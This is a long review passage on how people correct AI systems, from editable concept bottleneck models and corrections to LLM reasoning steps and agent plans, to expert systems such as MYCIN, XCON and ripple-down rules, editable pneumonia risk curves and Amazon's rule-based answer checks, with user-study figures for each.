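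A program can also take over a final step that the model could have handled. In *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory*, a model lists the candidate facts and a program then applies the rule that the latest one counts. On direct questions, this method was on average 10.8 points more accurate than the approach it replaced. When the researchers compared only different ways of applying the rule, the difference was 2.0 points on average and zero on the longest list, so most of the gain came from separating the two steps. The method brought no benefit on LongMemEval, a conversation-based test in which facts have no explicit version numbers.

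*Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (Yang, 2026) proposes building symbolic checkpoints into the model's own computation. In one example, a person can inspect and change a refund amount at a checkpoint before the system acts on it. Yang argues that editing written reasoning is unreliable because the text may not reflect the computation that produced it. Yang reports no experiments. The results with external programs suggest that an external checkpoint can work well where a form fully determines the answer.

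Many problems do not have such a form. Yang notes that a universal symbolic system would need to cover as many subjects as a language model does, and that Cyc, a project begun in the 1980s, shows how hard such a system is to build by hand. Exact rules also poorly capture knowledge that depends on degrees of similarity, such as whether two words mean nearly the same thing. A radiologist may judge that a joint looks much like those of other patients who soon got worse. If the model's judgement differs from hers, there may be no formula for her to correct.

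## Experiments with human participants

In most of the tests described so far, a program entered the right values. People can miss errors or correct them wrongly, and they also decide whether to accept the recomputed output, a step that the simulated tests leave out. Experiments with people therefore tend to measure team accuracy, which is how often the person's final answer is right with the system's help. A correction that fixes the model's output doesn't improve team accuracy if the person already knew the answer or doesn't believe the model.

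### Phishing emails and two sparrows

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran two online studies with 705 participants in total, far more than earlier studies of editable concepts. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people looked at photographs of two similar birds, Le Conte's sparrow and the Savannah sparrow, and said which was which. Everyone judged ten items in one of four conditions:

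1. **No support.** The participant sees only the email or the photograph.
2. **Label only.** The participant also sees the model's answer.
3. **Fixed concepts.** The display adds six concepts, such as "time pressure" for emails or "striped chest" for sparrows. Each has a box that is blue if the model detected the concept and grey if it did not.
4. **Editable concepts.** Clicking a box switches the concept on or off, and the model's answer updates.

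The researchers picked the items so that the model was right on eight of the ten. They gave no feedback during the task and promised a bonus to the most accurate people in each condition.

| Condition | Emails, % correct | Sparrows, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| No support | 76 | 73 |
| Label only | 81 | 79 |
| Fixed concepts | 83 | 82 |
| Editable concepts | 83 | 83 |

On the emails, all three groups with support did better than the group without it, and they did not differ significantly from one another. On the sparrows, only the two groups that saw concepts did significantly better than the group without support, but neither did significantly better than the label-only group. Letting people edit the concepts, rather than only see them, added at most one point.

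Concepts helped people catch the model's mistakes in the email study and accept its correct answers in the sparrow study. When the model had misclassified an email, people with fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label. For sparrows the model had classified correctly, accuracy rose from 74% without support to 85% with the label and about 90% with concepts. The published averages imply that people without support got roughly 69% of the misclassified sparrows right, and people with fixed concepts only about half. That difference fell just short of significance, as each person saw only two such birds, but it suggests that a plausible list of features can make a wrong answer more convincing.

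### Who edited, and what it was worth

About a third of the people who could edit never did (31 of 87 on the emails, 30 of 86 on the sparrows). Participants averaged about seven edits over ten emails and nearly ten over ten birds, with 60 boxes shown in each case. They were more likely to change values that disagreed with the recorded ones than values that agreed, but they left most of the wrong values unchanged. On the sparrows, they changed 33% of the values that disagreed and 5% of those that agreed. On the emails, they changed 22% and 9%.

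When Bogani and colleagues excluded participants who never edited, the editable group's accuracy on the sparrows rose to 86%, significantly higher than the label-only group's (p = 0.049). This is the main evidence that editing itself helps, but the participants who edited may simply have been more diligent. The label-only group also included less diligent people, but the researchers could not identify and exclude them in the same way because that group had nothing to edit.

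The researchers acknowledge this possibility but reply that self-selection can't be the full explanation, because the same exclusion brought no comparable improvement on the emails. The contrast looks smaller in their supplementary tables. On the emails, the editable group's odds of a right answer were 1.65 times those of people without support before the exclusion and 2.04 times after it. On the sparrows, the ratio rose from 1.98 to 2.69. The difference between the editable and label-only groups became significant only on the sparrows.

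The averages also imply that the 30 people who never edited a sparrow concept were right about 77% of the time. They saw the same information as the fixed-concepts group, which scored 82%, so they seem to have been somewhat less attentive or less able than average.

The evidence for editing is stronger within the group that could edit concepts. Participants classified 88% of the sparrows correctly when they had changed at least one concept and 79% when they had not. The difference remained among people who edited at least once, so it isn't only a difference between diligent and idle participants. But people may edit concepts for the birds whose markings they can see clearly, which are also easier to classify. There was no such difference on the emails (82% with edits, 83% without).

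The researchers excluded 38% of the people they recruited for the sparrow study, mostly for failing attention checks, compared with 9% for the email study. Of the 196 people who failed a check, 130 were in the no-support group. Those who remained in that group were presumably unusually attentive, which would make support look less useful than it is. To fill the group, the researchers stopped assigning people at random after the first 400, though they report that the results were the same for those 400 alone.

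### The three conditions

Bogani and colleagues conclude that editable concepts are more likely to help when people are unsure of the answer, when the concepts are objective and easy to recognise, and when people use the controls. All three conditions are plausible. A radiologist who is certain of a grade has little reason to consult a list of findings, and if she and a colleague can't agree on what counts as "narrowing", correcting the model's value for it won't help much.

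The first two conditions, though, rest on a comparison between studies that differ in both familiarity and clarity. The email task was familiar but had vague concepts, while the sparrow task was unfamiliar and had clear ones. Two of the researchers independently labelled the concepts and agreed on 74% of the email values and 90% of the sparrow values. Separating the two conditions would take an unfamiliar task with vague concepts or a familiar one with clear concepts.

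Another, simpler reason why editing did not help with the emails may be that even flawless editing would have improved the model's answers very little. On a test set of 1,000 emails, the model was right 92.3% of the time on its own and 93% when it received the recorded value of every concept.

The researchers renamed some of the sparrow concepts to make them easier to understand, after choosing the labels on which the model trained. The box marked "crested head", which the instructions explained as a small tuft of feathers, showed the output of a classifier that had learned "brown crown". The "warm-coloured eyebrow" box used labels for the nape (the back of the neck). A participant who corrected either box according to its definition therefore gave the label predictor a value for a different feature. This violates the condition that a value must represent the feature its concept names, and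 a study without the mismatch might find a larger benefit.

### Clinicians and card players

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) had earlier tested both specialists and lay people. Twelve dermatology clinicians, from trainees to consultants, each classified ten skin photographs as melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. A concept bottleneck model gave its diagnosis and its values for 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", each with a slider the clinician could move. Half the clinicians also saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the image that influenced a concept.

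Seven of the twelve clinicians used the sliders, 93 times in all. Those who used them diagnosed 78.6% of the images correctly, compared with 78.0% for those who did not. With so few people, only a very large effect could have been significant. The saliency maps made more difference (81.7% with them, 75.0% without), but this was not significant either.

In the second study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played 15 games of Blackjack, a card game in which players try to get as close to 21 as possible without going over. After the first game, a model suggested moves based on concepts such as the total of the player's hand and the dealer's first card. The researchers used two versions of the model and made one less accurate by training it on cards with differently drawn aces and sevens.

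| Blackjack model | Concepts right, % | Moves right, % |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 99.8 | 98.9 |
| Inaccurate | 96.4 | 81.3 |

A few wrong concepts thus spoiled many moves, so the inaccurate model should be a good candidate for correction. Of the 52 players with sliders, 23 used them, and about two thirds of their 243 edits were to the inaccurate model. Among players without saliency maps, those who edited this model made the best move 84.3% of the time, compared with 75.7% for those who could have edited it but didn't. With the accurate model, those who edited did slightly worse than those who didn't (83.8% versus 86.6%). Across all groups, editing had no significant effect on accuracy.

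Seeing the concepts raised accuracy from 84.6% to 91.0% with the accurate model and from 78.1% to 81.4% with the inaccurate one. However, the test was one-tailed, and its p-value of 0.042 would not remain significant after correction for the many comparisons in the paper.

In most cases, people's edits brought the concept values closer to the recorded ones, but oddly, the labels the model computed from the edited values mostly did not improve. The inaccurate Blackjack model was the exception. Furby and colleagues suspect that people and models rely on different concepts, so people correct values that have little weight in the model. Only 14 of the clinicians' 93 edits changed the model's diagnosis.

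Leakage would produce the same pattern, but the researchers did not test for it. Some edits were also experiments, so there is no reason to expect them to improve the label.

Bogani and colleagues list several weaknesses in these studies. The Blackjack groups had only 13 people each, and a slider is a confusing control for a yes-or-no fact, such as whether the dealer's card is worth ten. The clinicians' study had no group without support and no group without sliders, so it can't show whether the model helped them.

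### Why people gain less than simulations predict

The sparrow study allows an unusually direct comparison between human editing and the standard simulated test. On 59 test photographs, the model was right 81.4% of the time on its own and 100% of the time when it was given the recorded value of every concept. People who could edit the same concepts reached 83%, or 86% excluding those who never edited.

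Part of this gap comes from the labels. The researchers chose only concepts on which the two species differ, and the dataset records the same values for every bird of a species. A single recorded value is therefore enough to tell the two species apart, and 100% was guaranteed as long as the label predictor had learned which values belong to which species. The rest relates to how people edit.

People make few edits. The sparrow group averaged about one change per bird. The clinicians left most images alone and changed two or three of the 22 concepts on the rest. In the simulated tests by Koh and colleagues, accuracy on birds barely changed until the program had corrected several groups of concepts. Simulations that show the effect of correcting every concept describe a situation that hardly ever occurs when people make the corrections.

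People also edit concepts to see how the model responds. Furby and colleagues counted an edit as an error correction if the person moved a slider once, to one end or close to it, and counted all other edits, such as moving a slider back and forth, as exploratory. By this measure, almost half of the clinicians' edits and about two thirds of the players' were exploratory. In both studies, people made fewer edits as they got used to the model, except that players kept making about two edits per move to concepts the Blackjack model had got wrong. We would expect this if people first learn how the model responds and then intervene where they need to, although novelty wearing off could explain some of the decline.

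People are also often unsure about the concepts they are asked to correct. A radiologist who thinks there is probably a spur can't easily record that doubt if the control has only two settings. In 2023, Collins and colleagues collected graded judgements from people about the concepts in bird photographs and studied the effect of using such uncertain values as corrections. They found that training on uncertain labels may help models that handle these corrections badly. A slider would let people enter graded judgements, but Bogani and colleagues decided against one in their own studies because people would have had to guess what the intermediate values meant.

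The concepts people choose may suit them better than they suit the model. According to Furby and colleagues, a 2023 study by Barker and colleagues found that the concepts people identified in images varied widely from person to person, and that a model did worse with them than with concepts it had detected itself. A short list of concepts is easier for people to check but more likely to be incomplete. The bird model of Koh and colleagues has 112 concepts, but Ramaswamy and colleagues found in 2023 that participants prefer to see 32 or fewer. Bogani and colleagues kept to six for this reason, and Furby and colleagues put their 22 in a scrolling list.

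### Edits that people make well

Some kinds of edit seem to suit people better than correcting a concept in a single image. Yuksekgonul and colleagues asked participants to choose which concepts to remove from a post hoc concept bottleneck. Its training images differed systematically from the new ones, so some of its concepts had become misleading. According to Furby and colleagues, the participants' choices worked better than random removal and only slightly worse than fine-tuning the model or letting a program pick concepts greedily. Midavaine and colleagues later repeated the study.

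In 2023, Mysore and colleagues tested a recommender system that describes a user's interests as a list of concepts and suggests documents to match. Users could edit the list, and their edits improved the accuracy of the recommendations by 20–47%.

Both tasks spare people the hardest part of correcting an image model. To remove a concept, a person decides once whether it should matter, and the decision applies to every image. Editing one's own profile takes no expertise, because people know best which topics still interest them. The radiologist correcting the model on a spur, by contrast, has to inspect each film and can misread it.

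By contrast, letting people choose which parts of an image a model should attend to made little difference to their accuracy in a 2024 experiment by Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues. Participants who had this choice were right 72.7% of the time, compared with 73.6% for those who saw a fixed prediction. Both groups often agreed with the model whether it was right or wrong.

### Correcting a language model's steps

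The same questions arise with language models, where people have longer texts to check. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) asked 80 people to check how Llama 3.3, an open Meta model with 70 billion weights, had worked through mathematical word problems. Each person saw four problems, two of which the model had got wrong. Anyone who thought a solution was wrong could comment on the faulty step, and the model then kept the steps before it and redid the rest.

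One group of participants saw ordinary written reasoning. The other saw the reasoning split into steps, each with a goal, premises and a partial result, and could click on a premise to see where it came from. Participants rated the structured version 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale for both ease of use and usefulness, but it did not help them check the reasoning better.

| | Structured steps | Ordinary reasoning |
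|---|---|---|
| Solutions judged correctly | 62% | 68% |
| People who recognised at least one wrong solution | 13 of 37 | 24 of 43 |
| Wrong solutions put right, among those people | 36% | 60% |

The two percentages that Schröppel compared do not differ significantly, so they do not show that structure does harm. Their overall level is more informative, because half of the solutions were wrong and guessing would give 50%. More than half of the participants never recognised a mistake, although the mathematics was school-level. Schröppel suggests length as a reason. Each step in the structured solutions was self-contained so that people could check it without reading the others, but this meant repeating context and made the solutions about three times as long.

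*Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests Hippo, a prototype that displays the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, as a tree of topics. Users can add, change, delete or regenerate any branch before the model writes its answer. Hippo also pauses occasionally and prompts users for information the model has had to assume, such as their budget for a trip. Sixteen people each worked through two personal dilemmas, such as whether to take over the finances of ageing parents who don't want help. They used Hippo for one dilemma and an editable plain text version of the reasoning for the other.

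People felt more in control with the tree (5.75 against 4.19 on a seven-point scale) and more aware of the model's assumptions (6.25 against 4.69). They were not significantly more satisfied with the final answer. Since the dilemmas have no right answer, the study can't show whether the edits made the answers more accurate.

The most useful finding from Pang and colleagues' study of Hippo is how seldom people made edits unprompted. Only four of the 16 participants typed their own experiences or opinions into the plain text. "I know that I can edit, but I don't know where to start," said one. With the tree, everyone answered Hippo's questions but rarely made other changes while it was growing. An earlier version of Hippo asked for confirmation at every branch, which people found tiresome because it demanded too much attention. Pang and colleagues therefore flag only the branches where the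 user is likely to have information that the model lacks. This is the same idea as choosing which concept to ask about, but here it is based on real people's experience.

### Editing an agent's plan

AI agents take actions, so a mistake in a plan can cost money. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people supervise an agent running on GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, as it carried out six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking a flight. Some participants could edit the agent's plan before it began, some could approve or change each action as it happened, some could do both, and some could only watch. By design, three of the six initial plans were flawed.

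Editing the plans made them slightly worse on average, with quality falling from 3.8 to between 3.6 and 3.7 on a five-point scale. All three correct plans got worse, as did one of the flawed ones. The damage was clearest in an alarm-setting task, where the agent succeeded 95% of the time when nobody intervened and 75% of the time after people edited its plan.

Editing helped in one task, in which the agent had to buy one sum of money and sell another. The plan put both transactions into a single step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step. It never succeeded without edits and succeeded in 10–13% of cases with them, so most people did not spot the problem or did not fix it, even though a tutorial had explained the one-action limit.

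The result depends on how many of the plans are already good. Editing can't improve a plan that has full marks but can make it worse, so the more often a system is right, the more chances editors have to introduce errors. Even accurate edits do some damage. In the simulated test by Shi and colleagues, values taken directly from the labels changed 2.7% of the previously correct ImageNet predictions. Agents have improved greatly since GPT-3.5, and their plans presumably contain fewer blunders of this kind. Human editors would then have less to repair, and the remaining faults would probably be harder to see.

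Supervising the actions worked better in the one task where the agent had a good plan but tended to carry it out badly. The task was to plan a trip to Japan, and the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the request. It succeeded about 5% of the time when it acted alone and 23% when people could step in. Participants overrode the agent by specifying an action 445 times and explained what was wrong in written feedback 254 times. A specified action takes effect directly, without the agent having to work out the right one from feedback, which may take a second attempt.

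### Trust, control and effort

In a study by He and colleagues, people who had edited an AI system's plans were no better at judging when to trust them than people who had only read them. The researchers asked participants whether each plan would lead to the right result. For correct plans, 75–97% of the answers were right, depending on the task and the group. For flawed plans, only 3–27% were right, because most people trusted the plan.

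Furby and colleagues measured trust by how often clinicians agreed with the model, and found that some of this trust was misplaced. When clinicians left the sliders alone, they gave the same diagnosis as the model 82% of the time, although the model was right on only 70% of the ten images. When they used the sliders, they had agreed with its first diagnosis 66% of the time. The researchers take this as a sign that editing helps people adjust their trust. But clinicians probably used the sliders when the model looked wrong, so the model may well have been right more often on the images they left alone.

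The Blackjack players agreed with the model more often where they had made edits (87% against 77%), but accuracy did not improve significantly. People who adjust a model until it gives a sensible answer may be more confident in that answer than the adjustment warrants.

Editing may also lower trust. In both studies by Bogani and colleagues, people who had edited concepts agreed less than the label-only group that the system could do the task better than a novice. On a seven-point scale, their median was half a point lower for the emails and a full point lower for the sparrows. This was only one of eight statements, overall trust did not differ, and the effect appeared only after excluding people who never edited. Chance is a less likely explanation because the effect appeared in two separate samples. It is still unclear whether editing lowered trust, because people who already doubted the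 system may have been more likely to correct it.

In a 2020 study of interactive machine learning, where a model learns from its users while they work, Honeycutt and colleagues found that people who gave feedback trusted the system less and thought it less accurate, whether or not it improved in response. Searching for errors presumably makes people more aware of them. In the study by Pang and colleagues, one participant took Hippo's frequent questions as a sign that the model was not very capable.

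People nevertheless like being able to correct a system. In experiments that Dietvorst and colleagues published in 2018, participants were much more willing to use an imperfect forecasting algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even when they were allowed only small adjustments. This is compatible with the findings of Honeycutt and colleagues, who measured what people thought of a system after spending some time correcting it, whereas Dietvorst and colleagues measured whether people would accept an algorithm they knew to be imperfect. The 2018 result is a little uncomfortable for developers, because a control that changes almost nothing may be enough to win users over.

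Visible mistakes in the concepts can also make people reject a correct answer. In an exploratory analysis of the sparrow data, people who could not edit the concepts seemed less likely to accept the model's correct label when it had got more concepts wrong. People who could edit them showed no such tendency. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.042), but it suggests that editing has a benefit that accuracy figures don't measure. A radiologist who sees "spur: 0.2" on a film with an obvious spur may dismiss the whole grade. If she can enter the spur and see that the grade stays the same, she has a reason to accept it.

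Explanations that people can correct may also teach them how a system works. In 2015, Kulesza and colleagues tested "explanatory debugging", in which a program shows its reasons for classifying a message and the user corrects them. Participants understood the program 52% better than people who used a conventional learning system, and they corrected its mistakes up to twice as efficiently. TeachMe's users needed only a few corrections per question to improve its answers to related ones. In both cases the corrections lasted, so they could help with later items, whereas an edit made for one image of a sparrow does not help with the next.

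None of the studies compares the time people spend editing with what they gain, but some recorded how hard it felt. In the experiment by He and colleagues, editing the plan increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and supervising the actions increased effort. Participants who did both needed about ten minutes more for a study meant to take 30. For these participants, the agent completed 56% of the tasks correctly, compared with 54% when people only watched.

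## Deployed systems, case reports and legal duties

A system in daily use can need corrections for years. The longest record of such corrections comes from expert systems, which are programs that reason with rules taken from specialists. People wrote most of these rules by hand in the 1970s and 1980s, so they could read and change every step of the reasoning.

### MYCIN: tracing a wrong conclusion to a missing rule

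MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, worked out which bacteria were probably causing a patient's infection and recommended antibiotics. It reasoned backwards from a question, such as "which organism is this?", to the rules that could answer it, and from those rules to the facts they needed. An expert could use a companion program, TEIRESIAS, to trace a wrong conclusion back through this chain and fix the error. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) prints a complete session from December 1975.

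MYCIN had named *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* as likely causes of a blood infection. The expert rejected *Pseudomonas* and added that two other bacteria, *Klebsiella* and *Proteus*, were missing. TEIRESIAS then displayed the rule behind the unwanted conclusion, Rule 184. In plainer English, it reads:

> If the category of the organism is unknown, and the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen, there is weak evidence (0.3) that it is *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

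The expert judged this rule correct, but MYCIN should have been able to establish its first condition, that the organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of mostly gut bacteria. TEIRESIAS listed the two rules that could have established this and marked the condition on which each had failed. One applied only when the gram stain result was unknown, and the other only to infections caught in hospital. The expert found nothing wrong with these rules either, so a rule had to be missing.

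The expert typed a new one in English. TEIRESIAS misread its two conditions as four, printed its reading, and let the expert fix it in an editor. It also compared the new rule with existing ones on the same subject, which usually mentioned how the organism had entered the body, and offered to add that condition. The result was Rule 383:

> If the infection is a primary bacteraemia, the culture came from a normally sterile site, and the organism entered through the gut, there is strong evidence (0.8) that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae.

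TEIRESIAS reran the case with the stored answers. *Pseudomonas* disappeared from the list, and *Klebsiella* and *Proteus* appeared, because another rule could now use the category. One new rule had corrected three errors. An expert who saw only the output might have deleted Rule 184 instead. That would have left *Klebsiella* and *Proteus* off the list and removed a sound rule for later patients.

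However, Davis had staged the fault by deleting an existing rule, chosen to demonstrate as many features as possible. The program's records also list the author of Rule 383 as "Dr. Davis", so we can't judge from the session how well a practising physician would have managed. Davis thought that adding one rule at a time suited a nearly finished set of rules, where a single gap may well cause an error. Rerunning the case tested the repair on one patient, and Davis described a new rule's effect on all other patients as a difficult problem that the work had considered only briefly.

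### Why other people's rules were hard to change

The numbers in the two rules are certainty factors, which experts chose when they wrote a rule. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the last chapter of the MYCIN team's book about the project, relates them loosely to probability:

certainty factor ≈ (P(h | e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h))

Here h is the conclusion and e the evidence, so the factor is the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes. If an expert thought a conclusion 20% likely before seeing the evidence, a factor of 0.8 would raise this to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.84, or 84%. The chapter warns against taking the formula literally, because the experts' numbers also reflected how important it was to treat an organism.

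MYCIN dropped any possibility whose combined certainty factor was below 0.2. Two rules with factors of 0.1 combine to 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.19, just below the threshold. A third such rule would raise the total to 0.27 and put the organism on the list of possibilities. Experts sometimes chose their numbers with this threshold in mind, so the effect of a new rule depended on rules its author might never have seen.

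*Knowledge Engineering*, another chapter of the book, reports that some experts needed to see similar rules before they could choose a certainty factor, and some needed to know how the program would use the rule. The team had been partly wrong to expect experts to write rules without looking at the others. Usually an expert explained the change to a knowledge engineer, who put it into the program and reran old cases to check whether it had broken anything. The team built a library of test cases that could run overnight, with a record of every change in MYCIN's advice. The infectious disease specialists never routinely used the complete TEIRESIAS system.

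*The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* reports that people other than the original authors found MYCIN's rules hard to modify. One reason is that the rules did not record what kind of knowledge they contained. A definition, a cause, a statistical correlation and a pattern peculiar to one hospital all had the same "if–then" form. Readers could see what a rule did but not why it was there, so they could not judge what would justify changing it. TEIRESIAS required authors to type a reason for each new rule, which would have helped.

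MYCIN never became part of routine care. It did very well in studies of its decisions, but the team never ran the tests it had planned on hospital wards, and it retired the infectious disease rules in 1978. MYCIN's history therefore provides good evidence about how to repair rules, but little evidence about repairing them during clinical work.

### XCON: half the rules changed every year

XCON, first called R1, reached daily use at Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer maker. Digital's customers chose from many components, and some orders contained incompatible parts or lacked essential ones. XCON checked the orders and worked out where each part should go in the cabinets. John McDermott and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built it, and Digital took over maintaining it.

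| Stage | Rules |
|---|---|
| Delivery to Digital, 1980 | about 750 |
| Digital able to maintain it, about a year later | about 1,000 |
| Mid-1980s | 2,500 |
| 1987 | 6,200 |

The first three figures come from Polit's *R1 And Beyond*, an insider's account of AI at Digital. Most of the engineers in the first maintenance group had no background in AI, and none knew the language the rules were written in. They needed a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could take over. Digital later set up a fourteen-week course, followed by a nine-month apprenticeship, to train people to maintain such systems. This kind of maintenance is very different from a user correcting a rule between two orders.

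The last figure comes from *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway et al., 1987), which also reports that about half of the rules changed every year. At 6,200 rules, that is about 60 a week. XCON still performed satisfactorily but was getting harder to change, and Digital was rewriting it in a new language, RIME, to make maintenance easier. Wright (1993), writing from outside the company, cites Digital's estimate that 40–50% of the product knowledge changed each year and describes the upkeep as expensive.

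Most of these edits were presumably needed because the products changed and made correct rules wrong, not because the original reasoning was faulty. Any system with editable rules needs this upkeep if its subject keeps changing, and a test that corrects a model once doesn't measure it. XCON's record shows that people can keep thousands of rules useful for years, though it took a permanent staff.

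### Ripple-down rules: attaching a correction where the error occurred

Ripple-down rules, which Paul Compton and colleagues developed in Australia, deal with both problems by limiting what a new rule can affect. The expert adds each correction as an exception to the rule that gave the wrong answer and never rewrites an old rule.

Suppose, to invent a simple case, that a laboratory's software adds comments to blood test reports and has this rule:

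if cholesterol is above 5.5, write "Raised cholesterol, consider treatment"

A report arrives for a patient who already takes a cholesterol-lowering drug and whose value has fallen from 7.5 to 5.8. The pathologist rejects the comment and enters a better one, "Responding to treatment". The program then displays this case next to the case that led to the original rule, and the pathologist selects the differences that matter. The program attaches the exception:

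except if the patient takes a lipid-lowering drug and cholesterol has fallen, write "Responding to treatment"

The program considers this exception only after the first rule has applied, so reports with normal cholesterol cannot change. The earlier case also keeps its comment, because the pathologist had to choose a condition that the case does not meet. The exception can still have side effects for other patients covered by the first rule. For example, someone whose cholesterol fell from 9.0 to 8.8 would now get the reassuring comment, and the pathologist would have to add an exception to the exception. Knowledge can also end up in several places, since the rule for triglycerides may need a similar point about drugs.

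Compton and Jansen reported in 1990 on an older diagnostic system with about 650 rules, which had become difficult to maintain. A version rebuilt with ripple-down rules needed about 550 simpler ones, and people could add ten rules an hour instead of about two a day.

The later figures come from routine laboratory work on a much larger scale. A set of slides, *Ripple Down Rules*, summarises seven knowledge bases that pathologists built at a large private practice with laboratories in Australia and Asia:

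| | |
|---|---|
| Cases interpreted | 6,302,456 |
| Rules added | 16,558 |
| Total time | 353 hours |
| Time per rule | 77 seconds |

That is one new rule for about every 380 cases. The slides show a question mark beside their 0.2% error rate, which seems prudent because a log can include only the mistakes somebody noticed. The logs probably also miss some of the time pathologists spent thinking about a case before they opened the editor.

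*Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition* (2011) uses the same kind of logs, kept by the company Pacific Knowledge Systems, and finds that experts go on adding rules for years. This suggests the work stays manageable, although it also means the rules are never finished. In contrast to XCON, pathologists could make corrections themselves in little more than a minute. But the tasks differ, because each blood test report stands more or less alone, whereas the position of one component in a computer cabinet limits where the others can go.

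Beamtree (2023), which sells the RippleDown software, gives figures for 185 knowledge bases in 12 laboratories between April and September 2011. Of more than 7.5 million reports, 85.4% went out without a person checking them. People had to check the other 1.1 million or so, either because the software did not recognise the pattern or because a pathologist had written a rule requiring review of such results. The vendor's figures measure how much checking the rules saved, but not how many of the unchecked comments were right.

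### Editing the curves of a learned model

Some models have a form that people can read, even though they are learned from data rather than written by hand. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) used one to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The paper is the source of the asthma example that Ross and colleagues cite. In the 1990s, researchers had trained several models on data from these patients, and they found the misleading asthma pattern in one that learned readable rules. A neural network was more accurate, but they decided not to use it on patients because it had probably learned the same pattern and nobody could tell what else it had learned.

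The 2015 model is additive, which means that each variable makes its own contribution to the score:

log odds of death = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(blood pressure) + …

Each f is a curve or a pair of bars that a doctor can look at. The model also has some terms for pairs of variables. The asthma pattern was visible when it appeared again. The asthmatic patients had usually gone straight to intensive care, and a hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have denied that care to later patients with asthma.

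A doctor can repair the model by changing f₂. Suppose asthma contributes −0.2 and an asthmatic patient has a predicted risk of 10%. Setting the contribution to zero multiplies the patient's odds by e^0.2, or about 1.22, and raises the risk to 12%. The odds of every other asthmatic patient rise by the same factor, and predictions for patients without asthma stay the same. The effect is easier to predict than that of most of the lasting corrections discussed so far. Removing asthma from the data before training would be less safe, because the model could learn the same pattern from a related variable such as wheezing.

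It is much harder to show that the edit is right. The test patients received the same intensive care as the training patients, so the edited model will look slightly less accurate on their records. The data contain no asthmatic patients who were treated as low-risk, so they cannot be used to determine whether asthma's contribution should be, for example, zero or +0.3 for a patient who might be sent home. A doctor has to decide that from medical knowledge. In a simulated correction, by contrast, the recorded label is right by definition.

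*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a tool for making such edits, developed with physicians and data scientists. Users can drag part of a curve up or down, smooth out a bump or force a curve to rise steadily. The tool shows how many patients an edit affects and how it changes accuracy, and keeps a history so that others can review or undo the edit. Physicians had begun to use it on models that predict the risk from pneumonia and sepsis, and seven data scientists found it easy to use and suited to their work. These case reports are encouraging, but they do not compare patients' outcomes with and without the edits.

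### Rules that check a language model's answers

Amazon sells a present-day descendant of the expert system. Its Automated Reasoning checks, which became generally available in August 2025 as part of the Bedrock service, compare a language model's answers with rules that the customer can edit. The customer uploads a document, such as a company's policy on parental leave. A language model turns it into variables, each with a description in ordinary English, and rules in formal logic. For example, it might produce

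eligible = full-time and months employed > 12

The customer's staff can change these rules and test them on sample questions. When an employee asks the company's chatbot about leave, a language model translates the question and the chatbot's answer into the variables used in the rules. A solver then checks whether the answer follows from the rules, contradicts them or depends on something the employee did not mention.

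Suppose the policy actually requires *at least* 12 months. The chatbot correctly tells someone with exactly 12 months that they are eligible, but the check marks the answer as invalid. A personnel officer finds the faulty rule and changes ">" to "≥", and the check now accepts the answer for everyone in that position. This is a lasting correction to an explicit rule, much like those MYCIN's experts made. However, it changes only the check, because the language model doesn't use the rule to produce its answers. The edit affects what employees read only if the company's software blocks rejected answers or sends them back for rewriting.

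Amazon advertises "up to 99% verification accuracy". Its researchers' paper, *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025), gives the more specific figure of over 99% soundness, meaning that the method almost never declares an answer valid when it isn't. The system can achieve this by translating the same text several times and withholding approval if the translations disagree. This can leave many correct answers unconfirmed, so a customer would also need to know what share of correct answers the system confirms.

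Both come from the company that sells the product, and neither measures whether personnel officers notice a wrong ">" or correct it properly. Evidence from outside Amazon covers only parts of the design. Somov and colleagues found that models' answers followed edited forms much more reliably when a program did the calculation. But the translation from English is still a weak point, as it was when TEIRESIAS turned two conditions into four. TEIRESIAS printed its interpretation and waited for approval. Amazon's customers can also review the rules beforehand, but nobody approves the translation of each answer while an employee waits for it.

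### What people do when they can only override

Most AI systems that advise officials and doctors don't let them edit rules or concepts. The user sees a score or a recommendation and can accept it or decide otherwise. Several field studies have examined how well this works.

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff answer calls about suspected child abuse and neglect and decide which reports to investigate, using a tool that shows them a risk score from 1 to 20. For a time, a technical fault made the tool miscalculate some inputs, so some of the scores it displayed were wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later compared the displayed scores with the correct ones. They found that staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when departing from it required a supervisor's approval.

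The staff did not know about the fault, but they had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records. This let them form their own view of the risk, which an override requires. The participants who judged unfamiliar sparrows probably could not have done the same.

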